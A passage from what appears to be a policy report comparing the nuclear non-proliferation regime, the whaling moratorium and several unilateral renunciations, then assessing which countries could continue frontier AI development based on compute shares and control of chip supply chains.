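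The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted the treaty to work. They agreed on little in the 1960s, but they wrote most of the text together, and both pressed their allies not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, found in 2014 that states dependent on the United States had rarely started nuclear weapons programmes since it adopted a policy of sanctions in the late 1970s. Sanctions that deter such programmes seldom have to be imposed, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

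The exceptions came where a great power put another goal ahead of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States tolerated Israel's weapons, went easy on Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and later sought India's exemption. China helped Pakistan's weapons programme and has shielded North Korea from the harshest sanctions. Some of these four might have given up their weapons programmes if a great power had opposed them as firmly as the United States opposed South Korea's.

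The great powers had a material they could try to control, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants and equipment that few countries sell. The United States therefore pressed its allies to cancel plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and President Carter gave up commercial reprocessing at home. Khan's network did lasting damage because it sold a way around these controls.

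Alliances also reduced demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promises to defend dozens of countries, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and several of them could have built their own. South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s, when American troops were leaving, and dropped it when Washington threatened the alliance.

Many South Koreans would like their country to try again to build nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Gallup Korea found 65% in favour of an independent arsenal and 30% against (The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026)). Even among people who didn't think North Korea might start a war, 58% were in favour. A separate annual survey suggests that American promises have some effect on support, which fell from 69.6% in 2022 to 58.5% in 2023, after the United States strengthened its nuclear commitment, but rose to 71.4% a year later (Korea JoongAng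 Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026)).

The South Korean government says it has no plans to build a nuclear bomb because it would face sanctions. It does plan to build nuclear-powered submarines that run on low-enriched uranium and to launch the first in the mid-2030s, according to Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026). In an American survey, 58% of respondents supported the submarines but 71% opposed a South Korean bomb (The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026)).

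If South Korea built nuclear weapons, Japan might follow. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports an American think tank's finding that support for nuclear weapons in either country could rise quickly if the other got them first. Both have the industry to build a bomb much faster than Pakistan or North Korea did, so their leaving the treaty would probably damage it more than any previous departure.

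## What did the states that opted out of the whaling moratorium do to it?

A member of the whaling treaty can reject a single rule and keep its seat and its vote, whereas a government that wants to escape a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to leave the treaty. In 1986, the first year of the worldwide moratorium on commercial whaling, states that had rejected the moratorium took 97% of the whales killed commercially or under research permits. Yet this catch fell by about 95% within two years and has never come close to its old level.

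### The vote and the way out

Fifteen governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, mainly because the industry was running out of whales. The treaty created the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A new limit binds each member 90 days after the Commission announces it, unless that member objects. If one does, the others get extra time to object, so no member has to stop while a competitor carries on. Objecting carries no penalty, but a government that withdraws its objection can't lodge it again. Members were already using this right before the moratorium was adopted. Statistics Norway's whaling figures from around 1980 list a quota that did not bind Spain because Spain had objected.

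In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. Members meant the zero limits to be temporary and promised to consider new ones by 1990. The Commission's scientists worked out a cautious formula for safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994, but members never agreed on the inspections to go with it. Bringing back any commercial quota takes three quarters of the votes, so the zero limits have stayed.

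The moratorium exempts subsistence hunts by Indigenous peoples in places such as Greenland and Alaska. These hunts took 369 of the 1,213 whales reported killed in 2023, according to Statista. A separate article of the treaty lets any government give its citizens permits to kill whales for science, and calls for the carcasses to be processed.

### The catch since 1986

The table draws on the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. It counts commercial and research whaling but leaves out subsistence hunts and the few illegal or unofficial catches. Each column includes the Antarctic season that began that year.

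| State | 1986 | 1991 | 2005 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 3,028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 2,769 | 288 | 1,243 | 270 |
| Norway | 379 | 0 | 639 | 581 |
| Iceland | 116 | 0 | 39 | 148 |
| South Korea | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6,361 | 288 | 1,921 | 999 |

The 1991 catch was the lowest since the moratorium began, and the 2005 catch was the highest after 1986. Japan, Norway and Iceland together caught 825 whales in 2023 (Stanway, *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting*), which is 13% of the 1986 catch.

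The states that still hunt whales were whaling before the moratorium and found a legal way to continue or start again. No country took up commercial whaling because others had stopped, so hardly any of the remaining whaling is leakage in the sense of work moving abroad.

### The objectors that stayed

The Soviet Union took 3,028 minke whales, a fairly small species, in each of the first two Antarctic seasons of the moratorium. It then stopped commercial whaling for good, although the moratorium did not bind it. Its fleet was old, and whaling also put its fishing rights at risk. Under a 1979 American law, any country that undermined the Commission lost at least half its right to fish in American waters, and the United States had applied this law to the Soviet Union in 1985. Russia has kept the Soviet objection to the moratorium, but no one has whaled under it since 1987. Russia's only whaling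 is a subsistence hunt by the Indigenous peoples of Chukotka, in the far east, who took 124 gray whales in 2022.

Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982. It objected again in 1985, when the International Whaling Commission classed the minke whales Norway hunted as a stock needing protection (International Whaling Commission, 1998). In 1986, facing an American threat to its fish exports, the Norwegian government promised to suspend commercial whaling after the next season. For five years Norway caught fewer than 100 whales a year, for research. In 1993 it resumed commercial whaling under its objection, and President Clinton decided not to impose sanctions.

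Norway now kills slightly more whales than it did in 1986, but far fewer than its own quota allows. The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* (2024) reports that Norwegian whalers caught 414 minke whales in 2024, when the quota was 1,157.

### The two that left

Japan fished heavily off Alaska, so the American law threatened an industry worth much more than whaling. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection in return for an American promise not to use the law against it. Its last Antarctic season under objection was 1986/87. The next winter its ships returned with a research permit to catch minke whales, and companies sold the meat. The United States then cut off Japan's fishing rights, but by then American boats were taking most of the fish.

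Japan's Antarctic research catch grew from 273 whales in 1987/88 to 866 in 2005/06. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled by 12 votes to 4 in March 2014 that the programme's permits were not "for purposes of scientific research". The judges could not see how Japan had set its targets, or why it had not changed its plans when it fell far short of them. It aimed for about 850 minke whales a season and took 103 in 2012/13. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic the season after the ruling, then returned with a new programme to catch about 333 a year. It also told the court that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction in disputes over marine life.

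In September 2018 the Commission voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. But by leaving it also lost the right to issue research permits, and it stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to 307 in 2020. The Antarctic hunt had come to depend on public money, so some officials were probably glad of an honourable way to end it.

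Japan has since widened its hunt at home. In 2024 it added fin whales, which it hadn't hunted commercially since the 1970s, and its whalers killed 30 against a quota of 59. They caught 88 minke whales in 2025 against a quota of 144, and the 2026 quota is 145, according to Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido*.

Iceland voted against the moratorium, but its parliament decided by one vote not to object. It whaled for research until 1989 and left the Commission in 1992. When it applied to rejoin, it attached a reservation stating that it would not accept the moratorium. Members disagreed over whether they had the power to reject the reservation, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001). They readmitted Iceland in October 2002, again by one vote, though some accounts give 2003, the year it resumed research whaling.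 It resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Iceland's hunt faces opposition at home. In 2023 a government report found that some harpooned whales took a long time to die, one of them two hours, and the minister responsible suspended the hunt for most of the summer. In 2024 an interim government gave the last whaling company, Hvalur, a five-year licence. The current government plans to introduce a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The government has a majority, but Hvalur's head told Reuters that several such bills had already failed. In a poll that Iceland's public broadcaster reported in June, 41% opposed whaling and about a third supported it. By 9 September Hvalur had caught 80 of the 150 fin whales it was allowed this year.

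### Rule, stocks or demand?

Most of the decline in whaling happened before the moratorium. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), so the catch had fallen by about 90% when the zero catch limits took effect. The fleets had hunted the largest species first and moved on to smaller ones as each grew scarce. Vegetable oils had also replaced whale oil in margarine. By the 1979/80 season, Southern Hemisphere limits allowed only 8,102 minke whales and 264 Bryde's whales, according to the Marine Mammal Commission, and the International Whaling Commission had barred factory ships everywhere from taking any species but minkes. Norway, which started Antarctic whaling, had abandoned it years earlier.

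Scarcity doesn't explain the drop after 1986, however. Antarctic minke whales still numbered in the hundreds of thousands. In each of the first two seasons of the moratorium, Japan took 1,941 of them and the Soviet Union took 3,028. Since the catches were identical both times, the fleets were almost certainly filling quotas and could have found and sold more. Two years later the Soviet fleet was gone and Japan's catch was down to a few hundred. The moratorium and the American threats to fishing rights probably explain most of that, though the Soviet fleet was old, so it is hard to judge how much they contributed to its end.

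The moratorium gave the United States grounds to threaten sanctions, because American law punished countries for undermining the Commission's rules. But the moratorium's effect on Norway and the Soviet Union depended on those threats. Neither had a legal duty to stop whaling, and both stopped, at least for a while, when whaling put their fishing interests at risk. Once the United States was unwilling to impose sanctions, Norway went on whaling. The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties were written into the treaty, whereas these sanctions depended on one government's willingness to impose them.

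Falling demand seems to be the main limit on whaling now. Norway, Japan and Iceland all set their own quotas, but Norway's whalers caught little more than a third of theirs in 2024, and Japan's left more than a third of their minke quota unused in 2025. Japan's whalers did fill their larger quota of 187 Bryde's whales every year from 2019 to 2022. People in Japan ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s, and eat a few thousand today. In August, Japan's main whaling company took its new factory ship to the port of Hakata to persuade people to eat more (Fukuoka Now, *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut*, 2026). The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), which campaigns against whaling, calls the industry "propped up by government subsidies".

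The moratorium may also have helped to cause this fall in demand. Two generations of Japanese children grew up with little whale on sale, and a parallel ban on international trade closed the Japanese market to Norwegian whalers for years. So we can't simply separate the effect of demand from the effect of the rule. If the Commission lifted the moratorium now, the catch would probably rise a little, but there probably wouldn't be enough buyers for 6,000 whales a year.

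### Did the opt-out save the treaty or empty it?

For governments that cared about whaling, having no legal way to opt out of the moratorium seems to have made leaving the International Whaling Commission more attractive. Norway and Russia kept their objections and are still members. Japan gave up its objection and Iceland never lodged one, and both eventually left. Iceland rejoined only once it could reject the moratorium. Four countries are a small sample, and South Korea, which had no objection either, stopped whaling and stayed, but it was giving up only 69 whales a year.

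If the objectors had all left in 1986, the Commission would have governed 3% of the catch. Norway stayed, and it still reports its catches and attends meetings where most members condemn it. It is also better for a state to object openly than to break the limits in secret. In the decades after the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales that they never reported, while their government belonged to the Commission and claimed to respect its limits.

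However, Japan's departure did the treaty little visible harm. The moratorium stayed in place, no other whaling state followed, and Japan has continued to report its catches and now kills fewer whales than it did as a member. Perhaps Norway's departure would have done little harm either.

Whether the opt-outs made the moratorium largely ineffective depends partly on what one measures. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, roughly a third of the 125,000 or so they would have killed at their 1986 rate. The moratorium looks much more effective in the overall totals because the Soviet Union stopped whaling, though it had a legal right to continue. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that in 2024 a majority of members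 approved a European Union resolution calling the whaling states' catch levels "less conservative" than those the Commission considers sustainable.

Objections damaged the moratorium less than research permits and Iceland's reservation did. Research permits let Japan whale commercially in practice while claiming to obey the moratorium, which is worse for the rule than Norway's open refusal. Iceland's route is more dangerous in principle, since any member that missed the 90-day deadline for objecting could leave and rejoin with a reservation. No other country has done this, probably because so few want to whale.

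The opt-out probably helped hold the Commission together in the 1980s, when nearly the whole industry might have left, and matters much less now. It was tolerable because minke whales can withstand a hunt of several hundred a year, so a few whalers who continue don't undo everyone else's restraint.

The Commission now has trouble either loosening or tightening its limits on whaling. At its meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed talks on the "sustainable use" of whales as a step towards commercial whaling. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that supporters dropped the resolution on the last day, leaving the moratorium intact. A plan by Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, four votes short of the three-quarters majority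 it needed. Environmental groups quoted in taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) say that Japan, which gave up its own vote seven years earlier, has built an alliance of African and Caribbean members that votes for its interests.

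## When has one country's renunciation led others to follow?

Governments negotiating a treaty can wait for one another before giving anything up, but a government can also renounce a technology alone and hope that others copy it. The theory of treaties gives little reason to expect that they will. In the ten-state example, a state that restrains itself alone loses 2.5, and a second state would lose just as much by following it.

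Even so, treaties did follow some of the renunciations below.

| What a government gave up | What it cost | Could rivals see it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Little, according to most of its own officials | Only in part | A treaty in 1972, and a larger Soviet programme |
| US commercial plutonium, 1977 | A largely built plant | Yes | France, Britain and Japan went on |
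| US CFC spray cans, 1978 | Little, because substitutes were cheap | Yes, in any shop | A few similar bans, and a treaty in 1987 |
| US right to answer a chemical attack in kind, 1991 | Nothing until a treaty took effect | Yes, once inspections began | A treaty in 1993 |
| US destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Little | Yes, from the debris | Dozens of pledges, none from a country that had tested |
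| Anti-personnel mines in states near Russia, 2003 to 2012 | Little at first, more after 2022 | Partly | Russia kept its mines, and five states left the treaty |

### Nixon and biological weapons

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the American defense secretary, asked the White House to review chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces much of that criticism to the Vietnam War. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former colleague of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use.

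Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the declassified minutes of the National Security Council meeting on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the country had pounds of agent rather than tons, and that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. Nixon's science adviser said that a germ attack might take two weeks to show its effects, and retaliation with germs another two weeks. Laird thought the weapons had no deterrent value. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research, and Wheeler conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

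Nixon kept the chemical weapons. The military believed it needed them to deter Soviet ones, and Kissinger's briefing paper included the argument that giving them up unilaterally would waste a bargaining chip, which nobody seems to have argued about biological weapons.

Treaty talks had begun before Nixon announced the decision on 25 November. Britain had presented a draft ban in Geneva that summer, and the U.S. State Department's document list *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes a conversation that autumn between the American and Soviet foreign ministers about a Soviet proposal at the United Nations. In his formal order, reprinted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon told officials to support the principles of the British draft.

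But the renunciation did remove an obstacle to a treaty. Kissinger wrote to Nixon that the United States could support the British draft if it limited itself to defensive research, and would otherwise have to oppose the draft or seek major changes. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. Without Nixon's decision there might still have been a treaty, though probably not by 1972.

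The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Another invented example shows why a renunciation can fail in this way. Suppose a weapon costs a government 2 a year to keep. The weapon is worth 5 a year as a deterrent if a rival has the same weapon, but only 1 if the rival has none. If the rival gives its weapon up, the government's net gain from keeping its own falls from 3 to −1, so it should give up its weapon too. Leading by example is supposed to work this way. The ten-state model leaves this effect out because it assumes that a state's gain from carrying on doesn't depend on what the others do.

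The government has to believe the rival, though. If it puts the chance that the renunciation is genuine at p, the weapon is worth 5 − 4p, which falls below the cost of 2 only when p is above 75%. Without inspectors, Soviet officials had little reason to be that confident. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had secretly kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations helped convince Soviet officials that the Americans had never really stopped.

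A believable renunciation can also fail. If being the only government with the weapon is worth more than 2, a rival will keep the weapon whatever it believes.

### The right to answer in kind

The United States kept its chemical weapons as a bargaining chip for another two decades. It had promised not to use them first but claimed the right to retaliate with them, and in the 1980s President Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy nearly all the stockpile under a treaty, but wanted to keep 2% until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined.

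Bush gave up that condition on 13 May 1991. He renounced the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", but only from the day the convention took effect (Bush 1991, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). If the talks had collapsed, the United States would have kept its chemical weapons and its right to retaliate with them.

The United States wasn't really going first, either. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the Soviet Union had offered to go to zero in September 1989, one day after Bush presented his earlier plan. By June 1990 the two governments had also agreed to stop production and cut their stocks deeply.

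Negotiators finished the text in August 1992, fifteen months after the announcement, and governments began signing it in January 1993. *Statement on Completion of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bush, 1993) says the work had taken more than 20 years. The quick finish after the announcement suggests that the American condition had been one of the last big obstacles. But the Cold War was ending at the same time, and The Trench (2018) largely credits war in the Gulf with bringing the talks to a conclusion. Bush said that the war had strengthened his belief in a ban. It had also shown that the United States could defeat an army equipped with chemical weapons without using such weapons itself.

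Some Americans thought even this conditional offer conceded too much. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called for a new treaty that would let the United States keep a stockpile to deter Russia, Iraq and North Korea.

### Spray cans and American firms

The American ban on CFCs in spray cans worked mainly by changing what American companies wanted, and less by example. Sweden announced its ban first, on 23 January 1978, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). American agencies announced theirs in March, and companies had to stop making CFCs for most spray cans by 15 October. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) reported that Canada had arranged voluntary cuts, the Netherlands required warning labels, and the US government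 had invited the Soviet Union, Japan and western European countries to talks in Bonn that December.

The large European producers did not copy the American ban. In 1980 the European Community agreed only to cut aerosol use by about 30% and to freeze production capacity, when its factories were running far below capacity. By the mid-1980s Europe made more CFCs than the United States, and growing use in refrigeration, foam and solvents had offset much of the reduction from the American ban. Serious treaty negotiations didn't begin until the 1980s.

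The ban mattered to those negotiations because American companies had already lost the spray can market at home and could expect to lose more. Environmental groups were suing the government to regulate the remaining uses, and members of Congress were proposing that the United States make further cuts alone. A treaty would at least put the same limits on European competitors. In September 1986 the American industry's lobbying group endorsed an international limit. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a government laboratory, also advised that American policy should protect the ozone layer without putting the country's industry at a disadvantage abroad.

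A company may want a treaty that binds its rivals without wanting that treaty to be strict. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, DuPont told Congress in 1987 that ozone loss was not an imminent crisis. Only weeks before the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, its chairman wrote to senators that the science didn't call for dramatic cuts.

The Rapid Transition Alliance, which collects examples of fast social change, adds that the 1978 ban spurred DuPont to develop alternatives it could sell in Europe. This is less plausible, because spray can makers mostly switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which are cheap and could not be patented. The threat of further American rules is a better explanation for DuPont's interest in a treaty than the ban's effect on its research.

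### Carter and plutonium

Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or bombs. After India's 1974 nuclear test, American officials worried that a trade in plutonium would give many countries the material for a weapon. President Ford put commercial reprocessing on hold five days before the 1976 election, as PBS recounts. He lost, and on 7 April 1977 President Carter deferred it indefinitely. In his statement, reprinted by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, Carter also refused federal money to finish a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

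In public, Carter asked little of other countries that already reprocessed. According to Papers Past's *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, a newspaper report from that week, he said he had no desire to stop France or Germany from using their plants and would only urge them not to sell such plants to others. But he hoped they would reconsider, and his government organised an international study of the question, which ended in 1980 without endorsing the American position.

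France expanded its plant at La Hague, and in 1978 Britain approved a large new one at Sellafield. Japan started a pilot plant in 1977, after the Carter administration agreed to let it process fuel that the United States had supplied. France and Japan had little oil or uranium, and after the 1973 oil shock they expected plutonium to free them from imported fuel. The United States had plenty of coal and uranium. Giving up a weapon can make a rival's weapon less valuable, but the US decision against commercial reprocessing did not make plutonium less valuable to other countries. The United States also kept separating plutonium for its own warheads into the 1980s, which probably made its example less persuasive.

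Carter's narrower request was more successful. France and West Germany stopped offering reprocessing plants for export, and France abandoned a sale to Pakistan in 1978. American pressure on buyers and sellers probably contributed more to these changes than American restraint did.

President Reagan lifted Carter's policy in 1981, but commercial reprocessing has not resumed in the United States (Clements, 2024). Clements, who runs a campaign group opposed to reprocessing, attributes this to cost and technical difficulty. Keeny argues in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that two decades had proved Carter right, because uranium stayed cheap and the reactors meant to run on plutonium never became commercial. Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022 and was left with about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, enough for more than 17,000 bombs at the IAEA's figure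 of 8 kilograms per weapon.

One of the countries that continued in 1977 did eventually stop, but that was 45 years later, and it stopped because it had lost its customers.

### Shooting at satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from the earth's surface at satellites. Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites in such a test in November 2021. These tests scatter debris that can hit any country's spacecraft. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and that over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later.

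The pledge is easy to check, because several governments and companies track debris and can usually tell who caused it. It also required the United States to give up very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the United States shot down a satellite in 2008 with a converted missile defence interceptor, but had not said since the Cold War that it intended to deploy a purpose-built anti-satellite weapon. The pledge still allows the United States to develop such a weapon and fire it at a simulated target.

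By 2023 another 34 countries had made the same promise, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, and later counts put the total in the high thirties. But only the United States, Russia (counting the Soviet Union), China and India have ever tested weapons against satellites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022), and Russia, China and India have not joined. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling for the same commitment, while Russia and China voted against it and India abstained.

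No country destroyed a satellite in this way between the pledge and the end of 2025. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were four such tests in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021, and at that rate a gap this long would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that destructive tests bring little military advantage. If so, Russia, China and India may have little reason to test again, whatever the United States promises. The 34 countries gave up nothing by making the promise, though it may make them readier to condemn the next test.

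### Leaving the mine treaty

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or disturbs them, and they go on killing civilians long after a war ends. The United States suspended exports of them in 1992, and Belgium banned them in 1995. Other governments copied these steps, and in 1997 Canada brought willing governments together to sign a full ban without waiting for the great powers. By early 2025, 164 countries had ratified it. The American Society of International Law lists the United States, China, India and Israel among the countries that have not joined, and Russia never joined either.

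Russia's neighbours joined the Mine Ban Treaty even though Russia had not. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004, Latvia and Ukraine in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Poland had destroyed its whole stockpile of mines by 2016. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines along much of the front.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they joined the treaty (ABC News, *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*). The treaty requires six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, according to MAG, a mine-clearing charity. *Countries Leave Mine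 Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lehto (2025) reported for Reuters that Finland and Lithuania planned to start making mines again in 2026.

Ukraine also wants to leave the treaty, but a member that is at war when its notice period ends can't leave until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text doesn't provide for.

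These states had given up mines while their most dangerous neighbour kept them. Restraint was easy in 2005, when an invasion seemed unlikely, but that turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it would be in 2025. About 160 members remain, and most don't fear an invasion. The treaty has therefore lost the members for which restraint was hardest to keep up, though its ban still holds for nearly all the others.

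### Did anyone give up something they wanted?

A sceptic could say that none of these renunciations had much effect. Leaders give up things they have little use for, other governments do the same for the same reason, and a treaty records what would have happened anyway. The minutes of Nixon's meeting, the wording of the satellite pledge and Bush's condition that a treaty take effect first all support this view.

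According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme just as 25 years of work had produced a usable weapon, so he wasn't abandoning a failed programme. But supporters of his decision argued that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack.

The sceptic is mostly right about why leaders renounce things, but their motives don't show whether the renunciation had any effect. Nixon gave up little, but his renunciation allowed the United States to support a draft treaty that it would otherwise have opposed. The spray can ban cost consumers little, but it gave American chemical companies a reason to want their European competitors restricted too.

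How much the leader gave up also doesn't explain which renunciations others followed. Carter gave up a technology that the United States could easily do without, and France, Britain and Japan ignored him because they expected to need it. What other countries stood to lose seems to matter much more. The 34 states that matched the US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests had never conducted one, and the other countries that had tested such weapons did not join. Capable countries with something to lose joined only when they had a reason besides the leader's example. For CFCs, the reasons were mainly trade penalties, payments and new products to sell. For chemical weapons, the reason was the promise that rivals would give theirs up at the same time, with inspectors to check.

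Visible restraint did less to persuade other countries than one might expect. Anyone could confirm that the Barnwell reprocessing plant was idle or that American spray cans contained no CFCs, yet most large producers elsewhere carried on. Visibility matters most for weapons, because a government's main reason for having a weapon may be that its rival has one.

A renunciation ought to persuade other countries more when it involves a greater sacrifice, because only a government that means it would make that sacrifice. There are few cases to test this on. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its nuclear bombs, but this did nothing to ease the rivalries behind the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and both countries tested nuclear weapons five years later.

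## Which countries could continue frontier AI development if others stopped?

France, Britain and Japan could ignore President Carter's example because each had the industry to reprocess plutonium without American help. Far fewer countries could continue frontier AI development alone. At the end of 2026 the United States could, and so could China, though a few months behind and with much less computing power. Other countries would probably be able to within a few years, because developers need less computing power each year to build a system of a given ability.

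### Where the compute is

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million and says it has more than tripled every year since 2022.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10% went to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays these estimates. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful.

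The large clusters needed for training show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of their total performance and China 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a cluster's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters remotely. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of their data centres are outside the United States.

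Chinese companies also use chips outside China, so their compute is harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that they had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips, with confidence only to within a factor of ten. By autumn the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The estimates probably differ because of both growth and different methods.

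### Who is close to the frontier

The leading developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, so many of its staff are in Britain, though few of its chips are. China has DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and several others. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates have smaller developers, but none of these has trained models at close to the leaders' scale. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's database.

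Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models (the numbers learned in training), so anyone can download and run them. The gap between these open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough measure of how far China is behind. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On tests of hacking skill, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimates four to seven months.

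Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and if followers do this more than leaders, the gap between them looks smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so an estimate of four months might be nearer to eight.

Even an eight-month lead is surprisingly short when American developers have around 16 times as much compute for training. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the Institute for Progress calculates such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but observes one of 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale without permission, and China rejects the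 accusation.

If the Institute is right, China's closeness to the frontier depends partly on the leaders' progress. A developer that copies can approach the best existing model quickly, but it has nothing better to copy once the leaders stop. A lag of a few months is therefore better evidence of how soon China could match today's frontier than of how fast it could advance beyond it.

### Who controls the supply of chips

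No country makes advanced AI chips on its own. Several countries without a leading AI developer control a stage of production and could deny everyone else access to it.

| Stage | Leading firms | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
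| Other equipment and materials | Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu, JSR | Japan |

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, but it has no factories for advanced chips. It sends its designs to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan but increasingly in Arizona. TSMC then joins the processors to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch's work, nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch can trace them in customs records.

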